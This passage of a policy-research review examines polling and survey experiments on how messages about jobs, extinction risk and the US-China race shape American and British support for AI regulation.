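Polls suggest that fairness messages about jobs have a large audience. In March 2026 the American polling firm Blue Rose Research asked 6,594 people what the government should put first as AI grows. According to its report *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), 58% chose help for workers who lose their jobs, even if this limits technology companies' profits, while 20% chose incentives for companies to outcompete the rest of the world. People who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 preferred helping workers by 50% to 24%.

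The wording favored the workers' side because people who wanted incentives had to accept that companies might profit "while eliminating jobs in the US", a harsher drawback than a limit on profits. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that promotes innovation, dismisses the whole exercise as a messaging document for the Democratic Party. That fairly describes the final part of the exercise, which uses survey experiments to measure how more than 1,000 videos affected support for Democrats. Videos that attacked corporations and billionaires over AI raised support more than videos on other topics. But the experiments measured support for a party, and the example video promised guaranteed jobs, health care and housing rather than any rule for AI developers.

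Experiments that measured support for policies have found weaker effects. Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, gave Americans news about how technology would affect either routine or white-collar work. They expected this to increase support for AI regulation, especially among people who read about their own type of job, but found only a modest response on average.

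Part of the reason may be that people don't see automation as an injustice. Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, found that a story about automation did not increase Americans' support for government intervention. Her respondents did not think automation was especially unfair to workers, and they thought firms were justified in automating. A message about workers' losses must therefore convince people both that the losses will happen and that somebody has done wrong.

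Even convincing people that AI threatens jobs is hard. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 survey in which political scientist Anil Menon and his colleagues told three groups that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The groups' beliefs about the risk hardly changed. Information can also make people worry less. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024) found this among Americans and Germans who read scientific findings on automation's probable effects on the labour market. Opponents could use such findings to answer campaigners who base their case for rules on mass unemployment.

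The pessimistic politician's statement that Battiston and colleagues tested did better. It raised demand for political intervention by 6.7 points and increased by 12.1 points the share of people who cited job losses when explaining their view.

But this new demand for action did not focus on particular rules. The pessimistic statement raised support for constraints on large technology companies by about as much as the other statements did. The exception was a tax on robots, which had significantly more support after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one. The pessimistic statement did not make people more willing to sign a petition for protecting workers.

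A more personal warning may have a larger effect on support for AI rules. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Anelli and others in which workers watched videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and for AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Heinrich and Witko may have found so little effect because a news story about a category of jobs is far less vivid than a video of one's own work.

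These results help explain why the worker-protection argument was weaker than a warning about growth when Kuo and Gallego compared the two. Many people sympathise with displaced workers but think the answer is retraining or new jobs. In the Blue Rose poll, 54% wanted the government to respond to job losses from AI mainly by creating well-paid jobs, though the poll did not include rules on what companies may build or release as an option.

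### Promises to share the gains

A fairness message can also promise that everyone will benefit. *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), by Teneo, a consultancy that advises companies on communications, reports a randomised test of such a promise on 2,004 British adults, who were divided into six groups in early 2026. One group read about 150 words on how AI could make everybody better off by raising wages, helping small firms compete and creating secure jobs across the country. Afterwards, 46% of that group supported increasing the use of AI, compared with 45% of the control group.

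The margin of error for that difference is nearly eight points, so the test could have missed a modest effect. Only 43% of readers found the message believable, compared with 56% to 64% for the other four arguments tested. Only the message about better public services, such as shorter hospital waiting lists, clearly raised support for AI, to 56%.

Americans are similarly sceptical when leaders in government and the technology industry say that AI's productivity gains will benefit everyone. In a Blue Rose Research poll, 36% trusted this statement and 56% distrusted it. Yet Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports from a poll of 12,000 Americans that they want the gains from AI to be shared broadly and equally. They seem to doubt that companies will share them voluntarily.

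Supporters of AI rules could use that doubt to argue that only the law will make companies share. There appears to be no randomised test of that argument, and Teneo's experiment measured support for using AI, not support for AI rules.

### Blaming companies and billionaires

The same distrust suggests that naming a culprit might work better than promising benefits, and some British polling supports this. For its *UK AI Compass*, a project with the Minderoo Foundation, Diffusion commissioned a YouGov survey of British adults in December 2025. It found that 63.5% would rather "rein in the unchecked power of billionaires", while 27.1% would rather support business and engineers to drive growth.

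Most supporters of three parties that agree on little else chose the anti-billionaire position: 90% of people who intended to vote Green, 62% of Labour supporters and 55% of supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. Conservatives were almost evenly divided. Diffusion concludes that presenting AI rules as a check on billionaires can unite Green and Reform voters.

But the reported answers mention billionaires and growth, not AI rules, so people may have been expressing a general opinion about the rich. In the same survey, 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and secure, while 10% preferred voluntary guidelines. The two questions offered different alternatives, so comparing them directly is unreliable. Still, more people chose safety laws than chose the attack on billionaires, and Diffusion did not test whether adding the attack would increase support for the laws.

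Diffusion also played recordings of five policy messages to respondents, who turned a dial between 0 and 100 to show how persuasive they found each moment. A message asking for workers and unions to have a say and one about innovation and growth both ended at about 69. When people gave a considered rating afterwards, the workers' message rose to 72.2 and the growth message fell to 67.1. A message about paying writers and artists for the work that AI companies use scored highest, at 75.4. Its dial score rose by 11.6 points in eight seconds around a line that called unpaid use "robbery".

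These are ratings of the messages, and ratings can be misleading. In Teneo's experiment, a message about developing AI safely and responsibly was among the most believable and relevant to readers, but support for AI among those who read it was the same as in the control group. Dial scores are also hard to interpret. Two groups turned their dials below 50 when they heard, in the workers' message, that corporations wanted to replace British workers. Diffusion interprets this as dislike of what the companies were doing, but it treats low scores for other messages as a sign that those messages failed.

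In focus groups, many participants agreed with the demand to protect workers but disliked the patriotic opening about British workers, a problem that didn't show up in the averages. Several professionals associated the opening with Reform. An employment lawyer suggested naming call centres, hospitals, warehouses and classrooms instead.

In the United States, naming particular executives may divide the parties. Engagious, the message-testing firm behind *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), tried an argument about the people who run AI companies, naming Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found it fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the next round, Engagious replaced the names with an account of a real incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and reports a sizable persuasive effect. Most participants had not heard of the incident. But Engagious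 rewrote its messages between the rounds and did not randomly assign participants to groups, so it can't tell how much of the improvement came from dropping the executives.

There is little randomised evidence on party differences. Battiston and colleagues found no significant differences by political ideology in how people responded to their statements, including the warning that criticised tech tycoons. Even with a sample that large, the estimated difference between the warning's effects on the left and right halves has a margin of error of about five points, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

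FrameWorks recorded respondents' party allegiance but published no effects by party. About 40% were Republicans or leaned Republican, which is about 90 in each group. The margin of error for Republicans alone would be about six points on the 100-point scale, nearly as large as the 6.5-point effect of the text about power. Publishing the results by party would be worthwhile, but only a very large difference between the parties would be detectable.

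## Whether fear of extinction crowds out concern about present harms

The FrameWorks Institute and many critics of the AI industry think talk of human extinction draws attention away from discrimination, job losses and misinformation. Other researchers believe that people who start worrying about one danger from AI tend to worry more about the others. If the critics are right, safety campaigners take support from fairness campaigners, which gives the two groups a reason to oppose each other.

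### Why critics call extinction a distraction

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The next month, the editors of the journal Nature argued that picturing AI as an all-powerful machine leads countries to compete to control it, which brings AI companies investment and weakens the arguments for regulating them. They also objected that talk of extinction lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

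Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, made a similar accusation in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She said that executives such as Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei market their systems as superintelligent instead of discussing how unreliable those systems are. She also accused them of lobbying to regulate themselves so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. In *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, Hanna and Bender called for research and policy to focus on keeping people from using the technology to hurt others.

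In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) argues that a constant focus on the end of the world has made AI's existing harms worse. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic employee who had said on television that humanity might not survive the next five years. Marcus did not see such warnings as a marketing trick, and he thought Coxon had usefully shown what people inside the companies believe.

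Companies can also argue that fear of extinction distracts from present harms. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, said current problems with AI deserve full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. A company may be able to delay rules on hiring software by talking about future machines, or delay rules on its most powerful systems by talking about present harms.

### Why others expect concern to spread

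Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the critics' case as a formal argument with two premises. The first is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while advocating self-regulation, and shifts companies' public statements and politicians' proposals towards future risks. The second is that these effects distract from present harms.

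One analysis examined whether each supposed effect happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anybody from present harms. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry about extinction. Tobacco and energy executives were also powerful in policy debates, even though they usually played down risks.

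Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument that extinction fears distract from present harms is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs exist. Removing biased material from training data, for instance, may not help keep a system under control. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so the group is not neutral.

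In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price asked why people shouldn't care about both present harms and extinction risk, and about the connections between them. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that solving today's problems could help prevent extinction. For example, an auditor with access to a company's system could test both whether it discriminates and whether it helps people build weapons.

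Concern may also spread in the other direction, from present harms to extinction. Fortune (2026) points out that when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, he had to persuade people on the merits of his warning alone, because there was no public backlash to support it. By 2026 many Americans were angry about data centres, and Coxon's warning spread widely. But the timing alone doesn't show that the anger helped, because AI had also become far more capable by then.

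### What crowding out would look like

People who disagree about whether fear of extinction distracts from present harms often mean different things by "distraction". A person's concern about those harms, the rules they support and the share of political attention the harms receive can each change without the others.

| What shifts | Example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | Somebody reads about extinction and worries less about biased hiring software | Random groups read different messages and rate present harms |
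| Choice of rules | The same person is as worried as before, but now wants licences for powerful systems more than audits for bias | Random groups read different messages and choose between rules |
| Political attention | Nobody's opinion changes, but a parliament spends its time on licences and never reaches the bill on bias | Records of laws, hearings, news coverage and funding |

Fear of extinction is less likely to crowd out concern about present harms than to crowd out the time parliaments spend on them. A survey respondent can rate their concern about both extinction and discrimination at nine out of ten, but a parliament has limited time in each session.

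### The experiments on headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how such narratives affect concern about present harms. They ran three survey experiments on Prolific with 10,800 people, in samples balanced by ideology and gender. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

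Participants read five headlines with short introductions, except for a control group, which read none. One set presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another covered present problems such as bias, and a third described AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely those harms are within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings compared with the control group.

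| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI can cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Immediate harm is likely | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
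| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | No, narrowly |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction guards against false positives, since Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments.

The headlines made people more worried about extinction without making them clearly less worried about immediate harms. Nine of the ten changes were increases. The February result supports the idea that concern about extinction spreads to immediate harms, since the extinction headlines raised the rating of immediate harms by almost two-thirds as much as the rating of existential ones. But the same effect was weaker in June and was not statistically significant after the correction, so the evidence for this is also weak.

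The only sign of crowding out is the 0.42-point fall in May. It could be due to chance, but it is large enough to examine further. Averaging it with the June figure gives a fall of about 0.15 points, with a margin of error of about 0.2. Half the May sample was British and the June sample was entirely American, so the results may differ because British readers reacted differently. But if the Americans did not react in May either, the Britons' ratings must have fallen by more than 0.8 points, which would be a large effect for five headlines.

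The fall also appeared in the impact ratings, which are the hardest to interpret. In June, participants rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones but about equal in impact, although the end of humanity would surely be worse than a biased hiring decision. Perhaps people find it hard to rate the consequences of something they consider far-fetched.

The June experiment's published results imply margins of error of 0.25 to 0.3 points on its ten-point scales. Any crowding out is therefore unlikely to lower any of the three ratings of immediate harm by more than about 0.2 points, at least among Americans who have just read a handful of headlines. The results are weak evidence about people who have heard such warnings for years. Hoes and Gilardi also draw a cautious conclusion. The University of Zurich, where they work, quotes Hoes as saying that discussion of long-term risks does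 not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

### Whether the headlines changed support for rules

Hoes and Gilardi asked participants about their support for a petition on responsible AI development and gave them a chance to sign one. In May, the questionnaires also included questions on AI governance and policies. But the article gives no results for any of these measures, and the June experiment did not include them.

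General support for governance would be a poor test of crowding out anyway, because people might want as much regulation as before but prefer that it deal with future machines. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank AI's outcomes by impact and, in May, by likelihood. Rankings are a better test because one outcome can move up only if another moves down. The article doesn't report the rankings either, but the data are public, so other researchers could check them.

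A more direct experiment would show random groups the same headlines, then ask them to choose between, for example, bias checks on hiring software and licences for the most powerful systems. Without such a result, nobody can say whether extinction warnings change which rules people prefer.

### Americans in September 2026

The extinction debate reached a much wider American public in early September 2026, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. In the survey, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Respondents also supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, by 86% to 9%.

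Fear of extinction can't explain all of that support. While 25% of respondents were not concerned about human survival, only 14% opposed the standards or had no opinion. So at least 11% of respondents, or 44% of the unconcerned group, supported the standards without being concerned about survival. The question did not say what the standards would cover, so some supporters may have had discrimination or fraud in mind.

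Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Humans were the greater worry for 52%, and autonomous agents for 33%. So at least 40% of all respondents must have been concerned about human survival without choosing autonomous agents as the greater worry. Many people who fear a catastrophe seem to blame the people who would use AI at least as much as AI itself.

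That comparison does not set extinction against present harms, because a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon also counts as a human harming humanity. Expectations about daily life are a closer measure of concern about present harms. The share of people who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), and was 53% in September. The two-point drop is well within the margin of error, so the extinction debate did not noticeably reduce worry about everyday harm.

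Opposition to a data centre in the respondent's own community rose from 65% to 72% over the same six months, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Crowding out would predict a fall, but rising electricity prices are an obvious alternative explanation for the increase. Polls cannot show what Americans would have thought if nobody had warned them about extinction.

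People who worry about one AI risk also tend to worry about others. In the German interviews that Cremaschi and colleagues analysed, people who strongly believed that AI spreads false information had a 56% probability of fearing that it would become uncontrollable, and this belief was among the best predictors of that fear. The correlation doesn't show that one concern causes the other.

### The competition for political attention

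Voters may have little attention to divide between extinction and AI's present harms. Lakshya Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters, in which 27% thought human extinction because of AI was likely but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. By Jain's figures, about 2% of voters did both. Expecting extinction hardly made voters more likely to prioritize AI. About 7% of those who expected it named AI as a top issue, compared with about 5% of everyone else, a difference small enough to come from rounding.

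Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They say concern rises more over jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, extinction is unlikely to draw much public attention away from these subjects, though they were writing ten months before the debate of September 2026.

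The evidence on whether fear of extinction distracts politicians, as opposed to the public, is mostly circumstantial. Swoboda and colleagues point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses, and organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding. The British government's AI Safety Summit, by contrast, emphasised extinction. The research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument that influential policy agendas leave documented social and environmental harms less visible. It concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result does not settle the questions of funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

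Critics can also point to a more recent case. The day before Quinnipiac published its poll, President Trump announced that AI companies would police themselves through voluntary measures, including outside safety assessments and tighter internal controls, in place of new federal rules. Executives had agreed to this at a White House lunch after months of warnings about catastrophe, a sequence close to what Gebru describes. But Trump already opposed new rules, and without the warnings the companies might have promised nothing.

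## The race with China as an argument against rules

President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Many politicians and company heads make the same case against AI rules in general. This is the best-known competitiveness framing. It goes further than the warnings Kuo and Gallego tested, which told respondents that a rule could slow growth, because it claims that a rule meant to make Americans safer would put them in more danger.

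### How the argument works

People can believe AI is dangerous and still oppose safety rules because of the race with China. They might argue that if Congress made American developers wait three months for safety tests before each release, Chinese developers without that wait would catch up and then pull ahead. The Chinese government would then have better tools than the American one for hacking, spying and war. The tests might prevent some accidents at home, but a stronger rival could do more harm than those accidents.

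*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) gives examples from government and industry. Vice President J. D. Vance told a 2025 summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and also warned that authoritarian governments had used AI to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. OpenAI wrote to the US government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement just after Trump's inauguration in 2025, telling him that America must win "the AI War".

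Politicians have used the race with China to argue for a wide range of policies. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, a form of preemption. Supporters said the country would otherwise lose the race, but the measure did not become law. ArcaMax reports that Representative Brett Guthrie made a similar point about China when he called for faster reviews of broadband projects. A critic quoted in the same article accepted that the competition is real but objected that people use it to "unlock" policies, such as preemption, that should be judged on their own merits.

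The dispute is easier to follow as a comparison. On grounds of safety alone, a rule is worth having if

B > p × L

where B is the harm the rule prevents, p is the added probability that the United States loses its lead because of the rule, and L is the extra harm Americans suffer if China leads. Supporters of the China argument think that p and L are large. If China would overtake the United States anyway, the rule adds nothing to that danger and p is zero.

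### What critics reply

Abiri, a law professor, accepts for the sake of argument that national security comes first, but disputes the assumptions that a lead in AI lasts, that rules slow companies down significantly, and that racing without safeguards makes a country safer.

The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so Abiri thinks it makes no sense to give up safety permanently for a temporary gain in speed. A lead of a few months is worth less than a lead of ten years, which is a reason to think that losing it would do little harm. But a narrow lead is also easier to lose, and a few months could matter a great deal if the leading system can help build its successor.

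Abiri also argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research behind this claim is about environmental rules, and one review that Abiri cites found that these generally had small effects on competitiveness. Pollution limits may be a poor guide to AI, where a few months' delay could set a developer back a whole generation of products. But an audit causes little delay if the company can keep selling its system in the meantime, whereas a pause is a delay by definition. Someone could therefore accept the China argument against a pause but reject it against audits.

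The last reply is about B. Abiri expects that without safeguards, hacking and misinformation would spread first, then help with making biological weapons, and eventually AI systems that people cannot control. Americans would face these dangers whichever country was ahead.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that China does not clearly talk or act in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) before the United States. But if Americans keep describing a race, China may feel compelled to join one. The evidence covers only what China says and does in public, and a country could overtake the United States in cyberweapons without aiming at superintelligence.

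### A randomised test from 2018

In June 2018, the researchers Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested how several messages about the race with China persuaded 2,000 American adults. They registered their analysis in advance and published the results in January 2019 in the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. The study did not test whether the China argument is right.

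Everyone first read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in surveillance, autonomous weapons and other military systems. A control group of 510 read nothing more. The other three groups, of about 500 each, read one of these texts:

- **Nationalist:** The government should invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China and should work with technology companies, particularly on military systems. The text quoted a leaked memo by a senior security official who compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb.
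- **Risks of an arms race:** Both countries may rush to use military AI that they do not fully understand or cannot control, which could cause a catastrophe. Elon Musk warned that national competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war.
- **Common humanity:** This text described the same dangers in the same words, but replaced Musk's warning with one from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation but that researchers could also create it for the good of the world.

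Participants then rated two statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might worsen the arms race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. The table shows the average scores, calculated from the answers in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*.

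| Text | Invest more in military AI | Cooperate with China |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Nationalist | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Risks of an arms race | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Zhang and Dafoe report that the text on the risks of an arms race lowered agreement with military investment by 27%, and that no other text had a clear effect. The 27% is a relative fall in the average score, not a fall of 27 percentage points. The score dropped by 0.17 points before rounding, or 27% of the control group's 0.61. (The calculation gives people who answered "I don't know" the overall average, as described in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix A*.) The share of people who agreed with the statement fell only from 49% to 46%, while the share who disagreed rose from 14% to 20%.

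The percentage also depends on how the researchers numbered the answers. If they had numbered the five answers from 1 to 5, the control group's average would have been 3.61 and the same drop would have been about 5%. The effect was about a seventh of a standard deviation. In the Center for the Governance of AI's *Executive summary*, Zhang and Dafoe call it a slight decrease.

The fall might even be due to chance. The margin of error is about 0.14 points, so the true fall could be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.3. The experiment also made six comparisons with the control group, so the chance of at least one false positive was up to 26% even if none of the texts had an effect.

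The nationalist text is closest to the argument politicians use now, but it did not raise support for military investment. Support was slightly lower among its readers than in the control group, and the text is unlikely to have raised support by more than a tenth of a point. But the control group had already read that China was investing billions in an arms race. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding a nationalist appeal once people have the race in mind, and it provides little evidence about the effect of bringing up China in the first place.

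The experiment also did not include questions about rules for companies. Its closest item was the statement on cooperation, which gave common safety standards as an example. No participant read the argument that licensing or audits would let China win. Conditions have also changed a great deal since 2018, when few Americans had used a chatbot and the best-known Chinese models did not exist.

### Is there a newer test?

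No later randomised experiment appears to have tested whether the China argument changes support for AI rules. The closest is Gallego and Kuo's six-country experiment, but its arguments about the cost of regulation do not isolate the fear of China.

In an undated survey, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked the same Americans the same question twice. At first, 66% preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in the United States, and 19% preferred policies that allow it. After they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 50% preferred limits and 33% wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible.

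A fall of 16 points would be a large effect, several times larger than that of most messages in the randomised experiments on AI. But there was no control group that answered twice without hearing about China. Asking the same question again straight after describing a threat may also suggest that people are expected to change their minds. They heard no reply to the argument, so the result probably overstates the argument's effect in a campaign. Even under conditions that favoured the argument, more people wanted limits than speed.

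A proper test would be cheap. With 500 people who read the China argument and 500 who don't, the margin of error is about six points, so the test would probably detect an effect even half as large as this one. A third group could read only Abiri's reply and a fourth could read both, which would show how much of the effect remains when people also read the reply.

### How much Americans value the lead

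Polls show that most Americans want their country to lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 people that the research organisation funded and ran that spring. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more, and 37% at 10. The figures for concern about China becoming the leader were almost the same.

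RAND takes this as evidence that the public regards winning the race as a top national priority. The survey can't show that, because people rated the lead without comparing it with other priorities. Someone who gives the lead an 8 could give safety a 10.

Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, used worded answers instead of numbers and found less enthusiasm. Its *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 43% of 3,488 adults thought it extremely or very important that the United States be the world's leader in developing AI, 34% thought it somewhat important, and 22% thought it not too or not at all important. The first two groups add up to 77%, close to RAND's 72%, but a little under half of that 77% thought the lead only somewhat important.

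Two other surveys compared leading or competing with China with other aims. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten adults want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. Ortutay and Sanders add that about half called promoting innovation extremely or very important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that wants stronger protection for artists against AI, commissioned the other survey. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that AI guardrails and copyright protection had more support than the view that America must lead China in technology. The campaign had an interest in that result, but AP-NORC, which did not, found much the same order.

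### When people have to choose

Campaigners and pollsters have also asked people to weigh AI rules against the race with China. The AI Policy Institute, an American non-profit that wants more caution in AI development, asked 1,040 people two such questions in June 2024, and TIME published the results. The polling firm Change Research asked a third in March 2025, described in its *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*, and a fourth in its April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, which Swartz reported. Napolitan News Service (2026) paid for a survey of 1,000 registered voters by the pollster Scott Rasmussen. Politico published its own poll in September 2026, which Goddard (2026) summarised in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*.

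| Poll | Cautious answer | Opposing answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, June 2024 | A careful approach that stops the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use | Going as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% of each party chose caution |
| TIME, June 2024 | Using America's advantage to stop any country building powerful AI, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing | Building powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China | 50% to 23% |
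| Change Research, March 2025 | Strict rules to make AI "safe and fair", even if this slows innovation | Fewer rules, to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if this increases AI risk | 62% to 20% |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | Limited regulation is the bigger risk | Strict rules that might let countries like China lead are the bigger risk | 43% to 33%, with 23% not sure |
| Swartz, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if the country might give up its lead to China | Avoiding stricter rules to protect the lead | A majority for stricter rules |
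| Goddard, September 2026 | Slowing down is acceptable, even if the country may fall behind | Slowing down is not acceptable | Split |

The AI Policy Institute's two questions hardly tested the China argument, because people who fear China could choose caution in both without giving up the American lead. In the first, the careful approach was partly a way to keep AI from foreign adversaries. In the second, the cautious answer was to use the American advantage to stop every other country.

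Change Research's 2025 question put "safe" and "fair" together on one side. A voter who worries only about discrimination in hiring and a voter who worries only about losing control of AI would both choose strict rules, so the 62% can't be attributed to either framing alone. The other side was also less attractive because it required people to accept more "AI risk", with no limit stated. The question mentioned competitiveness but didn't name China.

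Napolitan's question is better balanced, with one risk on each side and a mention of which country might benefit. The cautious answer still won, but by ten points rather than 42, and nearly a quarter of voters were undecided. The two polls also differed in date and sample, so the wording may not account for the whole difference in margin.

### Why people want the lead and choose rules

In the same March 2025 survey in which 62% chose strict rules, Change Research found that 65% of voters thought keeping the American lead over China was a worthwhile goal. The two figures add up to 127%, so at least 27% of voters held both views. The share could be much larger, and would be about 40% if voters' answers to the two questions were unrelated.

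The two views are consistent. In terms of the comparison above, a voter can think that L is large and still prefer a rule, either because the harm it prevents is larger or because the rule is unlikely to make America lose the lead. Most of the questions leave voters to judge how likely that loss is, with wording such as a rule that "might" let China lead, or a choice made despite "potentially" giving up the lead. Someone who thinks American companies are far ahead, or that good rules help them, can discount the warning and choose the rule. That choice reflects doubt about the China argument and is little evidence of how much safety the voter would trade for the lead.

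Some Americans may also think the United States has no lead to lose. Pew found that 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, and a third were not sure. The belief dates back to at least 2018, when 46% of respondents to Zhang and Dafoe's survey rated American AI research above average or best in the world and 53% said the same of China's. People who think China is already ahead may see less reason to protect a lead, or they may be more eager to catch up, and no poll shows which reaction is more common.

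People can also see rules as a way to compete with China. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 63% wanted to ban exports of powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, and a majority wanted stricter security at AI companies. A security standard that stops a foreign government from stealing a model restricts American companies, but it also protects the American lead.

### Why Politico's question gave a split

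A Politico poll found much less support for caution. In it, 63% thought there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. Goddard gives no percentages for the split. If it was even, at least 13% of respondents thought AI might destroy humanity and still rejected slowing down.

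One likely reason is that the question was about speed. People can support "stricter rules" and expect companies to meet safety standards without losing much time, but slowing down in a race means losing ground almost by definition. Politico's question is therefore closer to a test of support for a pause than for audits or mandatory standards.

Asking whether slowing down is "acceptable" is also a demanding test, because a voter who leans towards caution might choose rules over speed in a forced choice but hesitate to call losing the lead acceptable.

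Mentioning a rival probably mattered as well. Later that month, 86% of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development, in a question that did not mention falling behind another country. But the question differed from Politico's in other ways, including what people were asked to support, so the gap between 86% and a split does not measure the effect of mentioning competitors. Politico's poll also cannot support the headline claim that fear of China "drives" polarisation over AI rules. Trump's voters put more weight on the lead, but they may have opposed slowing down because Trump did, and cited China afterwards.

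### The gap between the parties

Republicans care more about the lead than Democrats do, but the parties are closer when a question sets the race against something else.

| Question | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the US lead over China is worthwhile (Change Research, March 2025) | 80% | 53% |
| It is extremely or very important that the US leads (Pew Research Center, June 2026) | 54% | 34% |
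| A Chinese lead is a greater risk than rapid US development (America's New Majority Project, undated) | 47% | 37% |
| The government should help companies outcompete the world, even if this costs jobs (Blue Rose Research, March 2026; Trump and Harris voters) | 24% | 15% |
| Limited regulation is a bigger risk than rules that might let China lead (Napolitan News Service, March 2026) | 48% | 42% |
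| A careful approach is better than being first (TIME, June 2024) | 75% | 75% |

On Napolitan's question, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call light regulation the bigger risk. The difference is small enough to be chance in a poll of 1,000, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that only Republican voters accept the China argument.

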